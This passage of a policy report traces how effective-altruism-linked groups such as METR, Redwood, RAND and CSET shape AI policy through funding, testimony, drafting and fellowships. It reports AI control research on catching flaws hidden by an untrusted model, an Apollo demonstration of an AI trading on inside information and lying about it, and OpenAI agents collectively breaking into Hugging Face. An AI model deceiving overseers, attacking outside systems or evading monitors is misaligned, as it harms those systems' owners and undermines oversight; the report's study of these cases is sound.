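- People without expertise become able to make weapons of mass destruction.
- AI systems act on their own in ways that people can't control.
- The race to build AGI makes war more likely.

Only the fourth is specifically about loss of control. The first, second and fifth would be familiar to any defence analyst. The paper is an argument about what to prepare for and has no data for estimating how likely each outcome is.

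### METR

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems. It began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, another AI safety nonprofit, and became independent in 2023. METR says its main purpose is to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of the systems they build.

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and fitted a curve to the results. In simplified form, if a task takes a skilled person time t, the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + (t/h)^k), where h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which its chance of success is one half, and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of two hours and a k of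 1 would succeed on half of two-hour tasks and a third of four-hour tasks.

The measure gives officials one number to follow over time. But most of the tasks involved software and had answers that a computer could check, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do every two-hour task in a person's job.

METR's largest known source of funding is the Audacious Project, an initiative of the conference organisation TED that brings donors together to fund selected projects. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with RAND, including about $17 million for METR. The remaining $21 million or so may not all have gone to RAND, but it is more than Open Philanthropy's largest known single gift to RAND. According to RAND's *Canary*, the project aims to test AI systems for dangerous abilities before their developers release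 them.

METR's ties to effective altruism are mostly through funding and staff. Its supporters include Longview's pooled fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Effektiv Spenden, a German donation platform close to the movement. They also include Pew, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body. METR does not name Coefficient Giving among its supporters, though it says the list is incomplete. Ajeya Cotra, formerly of Coefficient Giving, is on METR's technical staff.

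METR is much stricter about industry money. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't accept donations from employees of the companies that build the most advanced models. But those companies do give it significant free use of their models, which it needs for its tests. A company that disliked METR's conclusions could make the next evaluation difficult by withdrawing access. METR's policy is to disclose conflicts of interest that it cannot remove.

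METR also works with UK AISI and has a contract to advise the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. The contract provides a small part of METR's income.

### Redwood Research

Redwood Research depends more visibly on Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest funder. Stan reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and Longterm Wiki lists an earlier general-support grant of more than $9.4 million.

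Redwood is a technical organisation rather than a think tank, and it mainly studies "AI control". Much safety research tries to give AI systems good goals, while control research asks how a company could still use a system without serious harm, given that this may have failed. *AI Control* (2023), by Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, tested ways to catch hidden flaws that a strong, untrusted model might try to insert into the computer programs it wrote. A weaker, trusted model scored each program for suspiciousness, and people checked only the most suspicious ones because their time was limited. One of the paper's better methods also had the weaker model edit suspicious programs. The researchers played the attacker by looking for the most damaging strategy the untrusted model could follow.

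This work has reached government through *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), which Shlegeris co-wrote with researchers from UK AISI. The paper describes how a developer might argue that its safeguards would hold even against a model that was trying to defeat them.

OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR as outside investigators after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. METR found in its August report that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Using two investigators is a useful check, but Redwood and METR are much less independent of each other than they are of OpenAI. Greenblatt, formerly Redwood's chief scientist, is now on METR's staff, and both organisations have received money from donors linked to effective altruism.

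### Institutes that grew out of the movement

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) was founded out of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in the effective altruism movement, and has also been funded by it. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that Rethink Priorities was paying for the new institute and had itself received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022 to study AI governance. A search for grants to IAPS by name would have missed this funding. The grant went to Rethink Priorities as a whole, so the $2.7 million is not the institute's budget.

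IAPS publishes reports for policymakers on subjects such as chip exports and AI security. Its *AI Agent Governance* (2025) covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It sorts possible safeguards by purpose, such as making agents' actions visible to outsiders or keeping agents under control, and argues that too few people are working on them. The report is mainly a survey of the field, and much of what it covers still needs testing.

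The Institute for Law & AI, also American, began as the Legal Priorities Project. Its 2021 research agenda drew openly on longtermism, which ties it to effective altruism, though this isn't apparent from its new name. The institute now mostly studies legal questions about AI. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue, without relying on longtermism, that designers should build AI agents to refuse to break the law, just as the law expects human agents to refuse an employer's illegal orders.

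In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience advises the government on extreme risks, including those from AI and biology. Toby Ord, one of effective altruism's founders, co-wrote its 2021 report *Future Proof*, which covered AI, biosecurity and the government's general handling of risk. This range of subjects makes the centre more like Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk than like METR or Redwood.

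The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, in Geneva, works mainly with the United Nations. It is tied to effective altruism through one of its founders, Konrad Seifert, who had earlier helped to start the local effective altruism group. The Future Society and the Centre for Future Generations also work on AI policy in Europe, but that alone does not tie them to the movement.

### Partial cases

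The Future of Life Institute is tied to effective altruism through Tallinn, who helped to found it. Matsakis notes that Open Philanthropy has supplied part of its funding, but its largest known donation came from Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency ether, who gave it cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021. That makes the institute much less dependent on Coefficient Giving than IAPS or Redwood, and it can make its own grants, including the one that paid for a director at Cambridge. In 2023 the institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. It also publishes research, such as its *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades AI companies on their safety practices, but its campaigning for stricter rules is relevant to how readers judge that research.

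The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that Caleb Watney and Alec Stapp started in 2022, has received money from Open Philanthropy but belongs more to the "progress" movement, which wants faster science and economic growth, than to effective altruism. It works on immigration and research funding as well as AI. *The Launch Sequence* (2025) collects its proposals for using AI to speed up science and for building defences against AI's dangers. Critics describe effective altruism as a movement that wants to slow AI down. The institute doesn't fit that description well because it wants more technology sooner, though it often agrees with effective altruists about particular policies.

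The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a mainstream defence think tank founded in 2007, also has a financial tie. Longterm Wiki's *Grant* entry lists one award from Open Philanthropy in 2021, of $101,187 over 18 months, for a working group on the risks of military AI. It was a project grant, small by the funder's standards. Matsakis also cited an unnamed source who said that IAPS was coordinating with CNAS. Neither organisation responded to her request for comment.

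In 2025, the defence think tank CNAS published *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, by Erich Grunewald of IAPS and Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress. They estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers hide their sales, so Grunewald and Fist had to infer the total from scattered evidence. Both worked at other organisations with ties to effective altruism, so the publisher's name alone gives a misleading picture of who was behind the report.

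### Research and lobbying

Most US research nonprofits, including RAND, are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which can do only a limited amount of lobbying. Many can opt for a test that lets them spend a set share of their budget on it, up to $1 million a year. Groups under section 501(c)(4) can lobby without that limit, but their donors usually can't deduct their gifts, as donors to charities can.

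The law also defines lobbying narrowly, as attempts to influence particular legislation. The definition generally excludes balanced analysis, advice that a congressional committee requests in writing, and advice to an agency about its regulations. A charity can therefore do a great deal to shape AI policy, and be in regular contact with officials, while truthfully reporting no lobbying.

The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, does both technical research and advocacy. In 2023 it organised a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Matsakis reports that it registered its first federal lobbyist the same year and that Open Philanthropy has funded it. A separate 501(c)(4), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, now does most of its political work. The two organisations have broadly the same aims, so their legal separation matters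 more for taxes than for judging the centre's independence.

The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI. The paper compares advanced AI to nuclear weapons. It argues that if one country seemed close to an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals could sabotage the project, and that this threat might discourage every country from trying. For this to work, countries would have to notice a dangerous project in time and be able to damage it without starting a war. Neither condition is certain, since AI development is easier to hide and move than a missile silo. Schmidt and Wang came from the technology industry, so the paper can't be treated simply as the movement's view.

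Other groups set out to influence lawmakers from the beginning. Eric Gastfriend, who had co-founded an effective altruism student group at Harvard, helped start Americans for Responsible Innovation and told Matsakis that he was paying for it himself. Daniel Colson started the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute in August 2023 with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance. By October the institute had met two dozen lawmakers and was planning to lobby formally. Colson had once helped run a project to create university effective altruism groups, but had recently tried to distance himself from the movement. Neither group was known to have received money from Coefficient Giving at that point, though outsiders could not rule it out for Colson's institute because its donors were anonymous.

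### How the organisations compare

Outsiders usually have to estimate a funder's share of an organisation's budget. A US charity's public tax return, Form 990, gives its total revenue but normally omits its donors' names, so the size of a grant has to come from the funder or the organisation. The estimate is only approximate if a grant lasts several years or passes through another body, as the money for IAPS did. The table compares seven of the organisations. "Unknown" means that the share or the largest funder is not known, even where some individual grants are public.

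| Body | Country | Kind of tie | Largest known funder and share | Government audience | Report from 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | US | Funding | US federal agencies, about 71% of income in fiscal 2025 | US defence and civilian agencies; allied governments | *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) |
| METR | US | Funding, staff | Audacious Project, about $17 million; share unknown | UK AISI; European AI Office | Investigation of the Hugging Face attack (2026) |
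| Redwood Research | US | Funding | Coefficient Giving, $36 million; share unknown | UK AISI | *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025, with UK AISI) |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | US | Founders, funding | Coefficient Giving, through Rethink Priorities; share unknown | US policymakers | *AI Agent Governance* (2025) |
| Center for AI Safety | US | Funding | Unknown; Coefficient Giving is one funder | US Congress | *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) |
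| Future of Life Institute | US | Founders, funding | Vitalik Buterin; share unknown | US and European lawmakers | *AI Safety Index* (2025) |
| Center for a New American Security | US | Funding | Unknown; Coefficient Giving is one funder | US defence and foreign-policy officials | *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) |

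## How reports and advice reach governments

Most advice on AI reaches governments in writing. A think tank's involvement can range from publishing a report that officials may read to helping write the rule itself. Outsiders can read the report but usually not the notes that advisers and officials exchange during drafting, so a think tank's influence is hardest to check at the drafting stage, where it is probably greatest.

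### Seven routes, from the most distant to the closest

An organisation can publish a report without anyone's permission, and anyone can check it, but officials don't have to respond. Many reports have no visible effect until an event prompts officials to look for ideas, sometimes years later.

A consultation response is a more direct route to government, because the government has asked for it. But the Trump administration received more than 10,000 comments on its AI Action Plan in 2025, including CSET's. A similarity between the final policy and one response is weak evidence of influence until someone has checked how many other respondents asked for the same thing.

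Committees choose who testifies, so an invitation shows some standing with politicians. Helen Toner of CSET testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in September 2024. *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024) describes a gap she saw between discussions inside and outside the leading AI companies. The hearing was about insiders' perspectives, and Toner had sat on OpenAI's board, so senators may have wanted her experience there more than CSET's research.

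Private briefings allow franker questions but normally leave no transcript. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged one for 16 September 2026 with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra. No AI company was due to speak, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. The article called Cotra an independent researcher, although she was on METR's staff, and such mistakes are harder to correct when the meeting is closed.

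A government that commissions a study chooses the question and pays for the work, but it doesn't have to follow the recommendations. The US State Department paid Gladstone AI, a small company, for a report published in March 2024. Gladstone wanted Congress to ban unlicensed training of models above a certain size, but Congress did not do so. Gladstone's chief executive had told VentureBeat that the company took no philanthropic money, so very strict proposals did not come only from groups funded by donors linked to effective altruism.

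Drafting help means supplying text that officials can put into a rule or bill. Companies do this too. In October 2026, Anthropic was showing members of Congress a draft bill on AI safety, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

A seat on an official expert group can be the most direct route for advice to reach a government, if the group writes the rules. The vice-chairs of the EU's code of practice, for example, helped write the text that companies later signed. But some seats carry very little power. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* mentions that METR belongs to a consortium that advises the US standards agency. More than 200 other organisations also belong to it.

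### RAND and the executive order of October 2023

The fourth section of President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, required developers of very large models, and the cloud companies that rent out computing power, to report to the government. *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) lists sharing safety tests among these duties.

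Six weeks before the order was issued, Jeff Alstott of RAND testified to a Senate subcommittee. Senator Ted Cruz pointed out in the Senate Commerce Committee's letter to RAND that the order contained all six of Alstott's recommendations. The match seems to be strong evidence that RAND's advice worked, unless RAND was already helping with the draft when Alstott testified. In that case, he may have been recommending things that the White House had more or less decided to do.

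RAND's president, Matheny, acknowledged a few days before Biden signed the executive order that RAND had helped with it. Accounts differ on how much RAND contributed. A spokesperson described initial recommendations for some provisions, whereas POLITICO reported that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4. According to Best of AI's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role*, a summary of the article, POLITICO's evidence was an AI researcher's account and a recording of an internal RAND meeting. Some retellings claimed more than the reported evidence establishes, such as DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), which says RAND drafted "the final documents".

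According to Liberty Nation, a conservative website, the researcher who spoke to POLITICO distinguished between helping an administration carry out its own priorities, which is technical assistance, and supplying those priorities, which the researcher called an "influence operation". The distinction is useful, but applying it here requires knowing who first proposed each provision, which RAND's drafts would help to establish.

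The reporting duty depended on a compute threshold, a rule that applies to AI models trained with more than a stated number of computing operations. The order set it at 10^26. For a typical language model, the number of operations is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training data. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would need about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just enough to cross the line. No publicly known model had used that much when Biden signed the order. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. The order also covered computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations a second. At full capacity, such a cluster would reach 10^26 in under twelve days.

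Regulators like compute because a company can estimate it before training a model, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested. But it is a crude measure of danger. Better training methods let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering models it was meant to cover. The order allowed the Commerce Department to change the figure. It is not publicly known who suggested 10^26, so crediting RAND with the number would be a guess.

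GZERO Media's *Biden plays big brother for AI* described plans for rules that would make companies disclose their computing power. The Commerce Department proposed a regular reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025. Two RAND researchers had warned in April 2024 that the order "could be overturned by a new president" and had suggested that Congress consider something more permanent.

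After the order ended, California used the same 10^26 threshold in its 2025 law on frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in 2026, also has a compute threshold. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, explains why the drafters returned to compute. An earlier draft covered only companies with enough revenue, so a well-funded laboratory with no products could have trained very large models without any obligations to the government. Under the newer text, the basic duties apply as soon as a developer crosses the compute threshold.

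The 2023 order would probably have included some form of reporting rule without RAND. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked the Senate in May 2023 for a licensing agency, and in July the White House had obtained voluntary promises from seven companies to test their models and share information about risks. GovAI's *Frontier AI Regulation* recommended reporting the same month, although GovAI was not fully independent of RAND because they shared a major funder. Mark Beall, who had led AI policy at the Defense Department, told VentureBeat that officials there were working on AI risk long before effective altruists "stumbled into Washington policymaking circles". He had some reason to stress this, since he helped to build that programme. RAND seems more likely to have affected the details than to have given the White House the idea of regulating AI.

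### CSET and the chip export controls

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. CSET had been publishing on the subject for more than two years.

*The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021), by Saif Khan and two colleagues, argued that the supply chain for chips has a few stages that China could not easily copy. It estimated each country's share of the value added at every stage. American firms supplied 39 percent of the total, firms in allied countries 53 percent, and Chinese firms 6 percent. The most important bottleneck was manufacturing equipment, especially the machines that print circuits on silicon, which came almost entirely from the Netherlands and Japan. A country that could not buy this equipment would have to keep importing its best chips.

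A later CSET report, *Silicon Twist* (2022), examined public purchase records of the Chinese military and found 97 AI chips, nearly all of them designed by American companies. The records don't cover secret purchases, but they established that American chips were reaching the military. The report came out less than four months before the controls.

The government's rules went further than CSET's proposals. In a 2020 paper, Khan and Carrick Flynn recommended tight controls on chipmaking equipment, but for the chips themselves they preferred to target particular users, such as the military. They wanted to keep China dependent on imports. The October 2022 rules restricted the equipment and also cut off the whole country from the top chips.

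The published record shows that CSET worked out much of the reasoning for the export controls in advance, but accounts of what happened next rely partly on inference. Jacobin argued that the controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed by" CSET, because people from the centre had earlier written in favour of such controls and had taken White House jobs. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) adds official documents on the hiring of one of them, Ben Buchanan, whom Semafor had called a key architect of the controls. The documents confirm how he got the job but, as the Washington Examiner acknowledges, do not show that CSET or its donors directed the policy. Buchanan said he answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

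A lot of the pressure for controls came from outside CSET. The first Trump administration had pressed the Dutch government to block the sale of the most advanced printing machines to China, and in 2020 it cut off the Chinese company Huawei from many foreign-made chips. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, recommended controls on equipment in cooperation with the Netherlands and Japan. Matheny was one of its commissioners, so the commission wasn't completely separate from CSET. The US government would very likely have tightened the controls in some way without CSET. The centre's research may have made officials more confident about which machines and chips to restrict, which is a real contribution, though smaller than directing the policy.

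*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how members of both parties pushed for stricter chip controls that month after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset.

### Britain before the Bletchley summit

The British government changed its approach quickly in 2023. Its white paper in March proposed no new regulator and no new legal duties at first. By November it had hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and set up what is now UK AISI.

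Researchers had proposed something similar two years earlier. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that governments should themselves measure the abilities of AI systems and stop relying on companies for the information. Whittlestone later led AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, whose report *Future Proof* had asked the government to track progress in AI and bring in more technical experts. UK AISI's work matches both proposals fairly well, but that does not establish that ministers got the idea from either document.

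The link is easier to document after April 2023, when the government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce. The taskforce's first progress report, published that September, listed partners including the Center for AI Safety and the team that became METR, alongside a cybersecurity company and a group that works on public participation in AI. At the summit, Apollo Research, a new London organisation that tests models for deception, demonstrated an AI system that traded on inside information and then lied about it. These groups supplied technical help and evidence, but by then the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had already announced the summit. On 26 October he said the taskforce would become a permanent institute.

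People and organisations with no particular connection to effective altruism also wanted a government AI body. The Tony Blair Institute called in June 2023 for a national laboratory to test advanced AI. Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May, and he wanted Britain to have a leading role in AI. ChatGPT had also made the subject hard to ignore. The government would probably have set up some kind of AI body anyway, since it had promised the money before most of this advice arrived. It was less certain to focus that body on testing the most powerful models for catastrophic risk, and the researchers may have had more influence on that choice.

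### The EU's rules for general-purpose AI

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI by its use, for example in hiring or policing. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. In its consultation response that summer, the Future of Life Institute objected that the proposal assumed each system would have only a few intended purposes. A draft from the EU's member states mentioned general-purpose AI in November 2021, though mainly to exempt it from the rules. Later drafts gradually added duties. The timing is consistent with the institute having influenced the change, but many others had access to the same officials.

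The law the EU agreed in December 2023 has a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A model above the EU threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can change the threshold.

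The Act left much of the detail to a code of practice. Independent experts chaired the working groups that wrote it, and nearly 1,000 participants could comment on successive drafts, which are public. GovAI's Anderljung was a vice-chair of the group on how companies should manage risk internally. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the best-known advocates of stronger AI safety rules, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. Most leading developers signed it after its publication in July 2025, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

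This is the best-documented case of someone from one of these organisations influencing an official text. The experts' influence was limited, because the Act had already fixed what the code had to cover, and the Commission and member states had to approve the result. The law has also begun to affect companies' behaviour. OpenAI has used the law's incident-reporting procedure after its agents misused a German wiki, according to The Next Web.

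Some of effective altruism's sharpest critics also wanted the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose AI. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, which concentrates on present harms from AI and the power of technology companies, organised a statement against exempting general-purpose AI from the Act. Its signatories included Timnit Gebru, a leading critic of the movement. The European Parliament also supported rules for these models. Companies opposed them, and late in the negotiations so did France, Germany and Italy, which wanted codes of conduct instead of binding duties. ChatGPT probably did more than any think tank to make the exemption untenable. But the safety chapter of the Act's code of practice might have been less detailed if different people had written it.

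### The International AI Safety Report 2026

The International AI Safety Report summarises research on what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how people might manage them. Britain commissioned the series after the Bletchley summit, and the second edition appeared in February 2026. Bengio chaired it and more than 100 experts contributed. The lead writers were Stephen Clare, who had worked for Founders Pledge, and Carina Prunkl, a philosopher at the French research institute Inria. More than 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD nominated members of an advisory panel that could comment on drafts.

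The British government supports the report through UK AISI, which provides its secretariat. That makes it a government project, but Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, has received money from Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, and some of the writers work at organisations that depend on the same donors. Others have no such tie, so the report does not simply express the movement's views. One of them, Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, is well known for arguing that people should treat AI as a normal technology.

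The International AI Safety Report's influence on government decisions is also very hard to trace, because the report deliberately makes no policy recommendations that could be compared with a law. Bengio worked on both the report and the EU code, but that doesn't show that the report influenced the code. The United States took part in the first edition but declined to back the second, which limits the report's use as a statement of what governments agree on.

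Other bodies would probably have produced a similar assessment if Britain had not. Climate policy had long offered a model, and the United Nations agreed in August 2025 to set up its own 40-member scientific panel on AI. Britain's early start mostly affected who did the work and how much attention they gave to catastrophic risk.

### Congress and the Hugging Face investigation

Soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which happened during an internal test, METR called for independent investigations of such incidents. On 26 August 2026, it published one with Redwood, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators had worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They wrote that, apart from what they noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

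On 9 September, within two weeks of the report, Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman of a Senate subcommittee, opened an inquiry and sent OpenAI 16 questions. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reports that he cited the investigation in his letter when he accused OpenAI of continuing its tests after it knew the agents were misbehaving. His citation makes the link between the report and an official action unusually clear.

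Hawley also criticised OpenAI over the report's limits, complaining that the investigators "had limited visibility" into what led to the attack and what followed (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Greg Casar, a Democrat in the House, told OpenAI that giving "hand-picked investigators" six days of supervised access was not the same as releasing the information. He also noted that the investigators could not rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis.

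On 30 September METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to Hawley's subcommittee. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) page also lists the head of Apollo Research, a law professor and an executive from an industrial cybersecurity company as witnesses. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), Painter told senators that policymakers needed reliable information about what AI systems had done. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that he asked the government and companies to publish more about AI incidents and safeguards, and that several lawmakers agreed. But Hawley mostly wanted to make developers pay for damage, which was not Painter's main request. Others worried about falling behind China, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*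 (Liu, 2026) reports. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

Other organisations used the findings too. In July Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI had called for better reporting rules in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). METR's report gave them better evidence for this position, and in September they cited it in a newspaper article that proposed a federal body to investigate AI incidents, modelled on the one for plane crashes. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes their point that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the breach had done so "at OpenAI's discretion".

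Much of the pressure on Congress came before the METR and Redwood report. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, proposed government testing of powerful models before OpenAI disclosed the breach, as Henrys notes in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*. By 23 July members of the House had proposed two bills, one to let officials shut down dangerous models and one to require independent audits, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, wrote to Congress about the breach on 29 July. The next day, Branch (2026) demanded a congressional investigation in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*. The Stanford Review, a student newspaper that accuses effective altruists of orchestrating the political response,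 says the METR and Redwood report laid the groundwork for later events, though its own timeline puts the first bills more than a month before the report.

Later pressure also had other causes. Three senators were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill in September, and people involved said the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could cause human extinction. LaCasse (2026) relays their account in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* and adds that OpenAI was lobbying for national rules at the same time. The day before the hearing, the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, published its own advice in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026).

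Some kind of inquiry was therefore likely even without METR and Redwood, though Hawley would have had less evidence for his accusation that OpenAI knew about the problem and carried on. The United States still had no federal AI law in mid-October. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and promised more investigations, but on 1 December Lau and colleagues still found it unclear what form Congress's work on AI would take.

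## Fellows, advisers and officials

Organisations linked to effective altruism also reach governments through individual officials and fellows. Some officials used to work at the research centres that now advise them. Fellows take up placements in government offices or think tanks, and an outside organisation pays their salaries. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit, runs the best-known placement programme with ties to the movement.

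### How a Horizon placement works

Horizon chooses its fellows through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), which reprints the call for the 2027 cohort. Applicants should know a lot about AI, biotechnology or another new technology, but they don't need policy experience. They can apply for places in the executive branch, Congress or think tanks, though junior fellows can only go to think tanks.

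Training is part-time and mostly remote from January to March. Fellows learn how the federal government works and how to write memos, then spend a weekend meeting people in Washington. In April and May they look for a host. Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps with interview practice, but fellows decide which offices to approach, and each office decides whether to accept them. Most fellows get more than one offer. A placement lasts six months for junior fellows and a year for everyone else, with the possibility of a second term.

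Horizon pays the fellow, while the host supervises and directs the work. The base salary for ordinary fellows was $105,000 in 2023. It is $113,000 for the 2026 cohort, according to Opportunity Desk, and $130,000 for 2027, when a new class of senior fellows will receive at least $190,000. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that he didn't want to pay so much that he attracted people who would later refuse a government salary.

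Horizon seems to have relaxed that rule as demand for AI experts has grown. In July 2026 it advertised a separate programme for experienced people who could quickly start work on AI security in federal agencies. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists senior pay starting at $250,000. The ordinary federal pay scale stops just under $200,000, so some of these fellows would probably have to take a pay cut to become permanent officials.

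### Which ethics rules apply

POLITICO reported in 2023 that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay for fellows in government. People assigned to federal agencies under the act must obey the criminal conflict-of-interest law, which forbids them to take part in particular matters in which they or their employer have a financial interest.

A fellow who works full time in a Senate office for more than 90 days a year, without being a government employee, must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. The supervisor must also report who is paying the fellow. Under House ethics guidance, an office may not give a fellow paid by an outside sponsor duties that benefit the sponsor, except by broadening the fellow's knowledge.

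These rules are easiest to apply when the sponsor has money at stake. An engineer on loan from an aerospace company shouldn't help write a law that gives the company a contract. But a foundation that wants stricter AI laws may gain nothing financially when Congress passes one, and it is unclear whether getting the policy it wanted counts as a benefit.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told POLITICO that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. He also saw a conflict of interest in the ties that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had to OpenAI and Anthropic. Taken strictly, his rule would keep Horizon's fellows away from much of AI policy, the main work offices want them for. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full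 disclosure of where the fellows came from, which would be much easier to put into practice. Horizon already names its fellows and their hosts on its website, but its money is harder to trace.

### The funder's part in the programme

Horizon's programme began as the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship. In January 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside $2,869,940 for the first 15 fellows. Ten went to think tanks, including the Brookings Institution, the Carnegie Endowment and CSET. Three went to the executive branch (the Pentagon's policy office, the health department and the cybersecurity agency), and two to the Senate.

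Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was training 35 more for 2026, its largest cohort so far, according to its January job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). The three cohorts from 2023 to 2025 therefore averaged about 22 fellows each. TechCongress, an older programme that places technologists only in Congress, has placed 140 people since it began, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026).

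Some fellows were well placed to affect AI policy. In 2023 the three senators closest to Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, on AI legislation (Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young) each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Other fellows were at the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the House Science Committee. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and noted that the conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken fellows.

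Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, told POLITICO that the funder "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows", even before Horizon became a separate organisation. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had run the project independently from the start, and that Horizon turns down donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policies. He also denied that Horizon directed fellows to particular congressional offices or screened applicants for belief in long-term AI risks.

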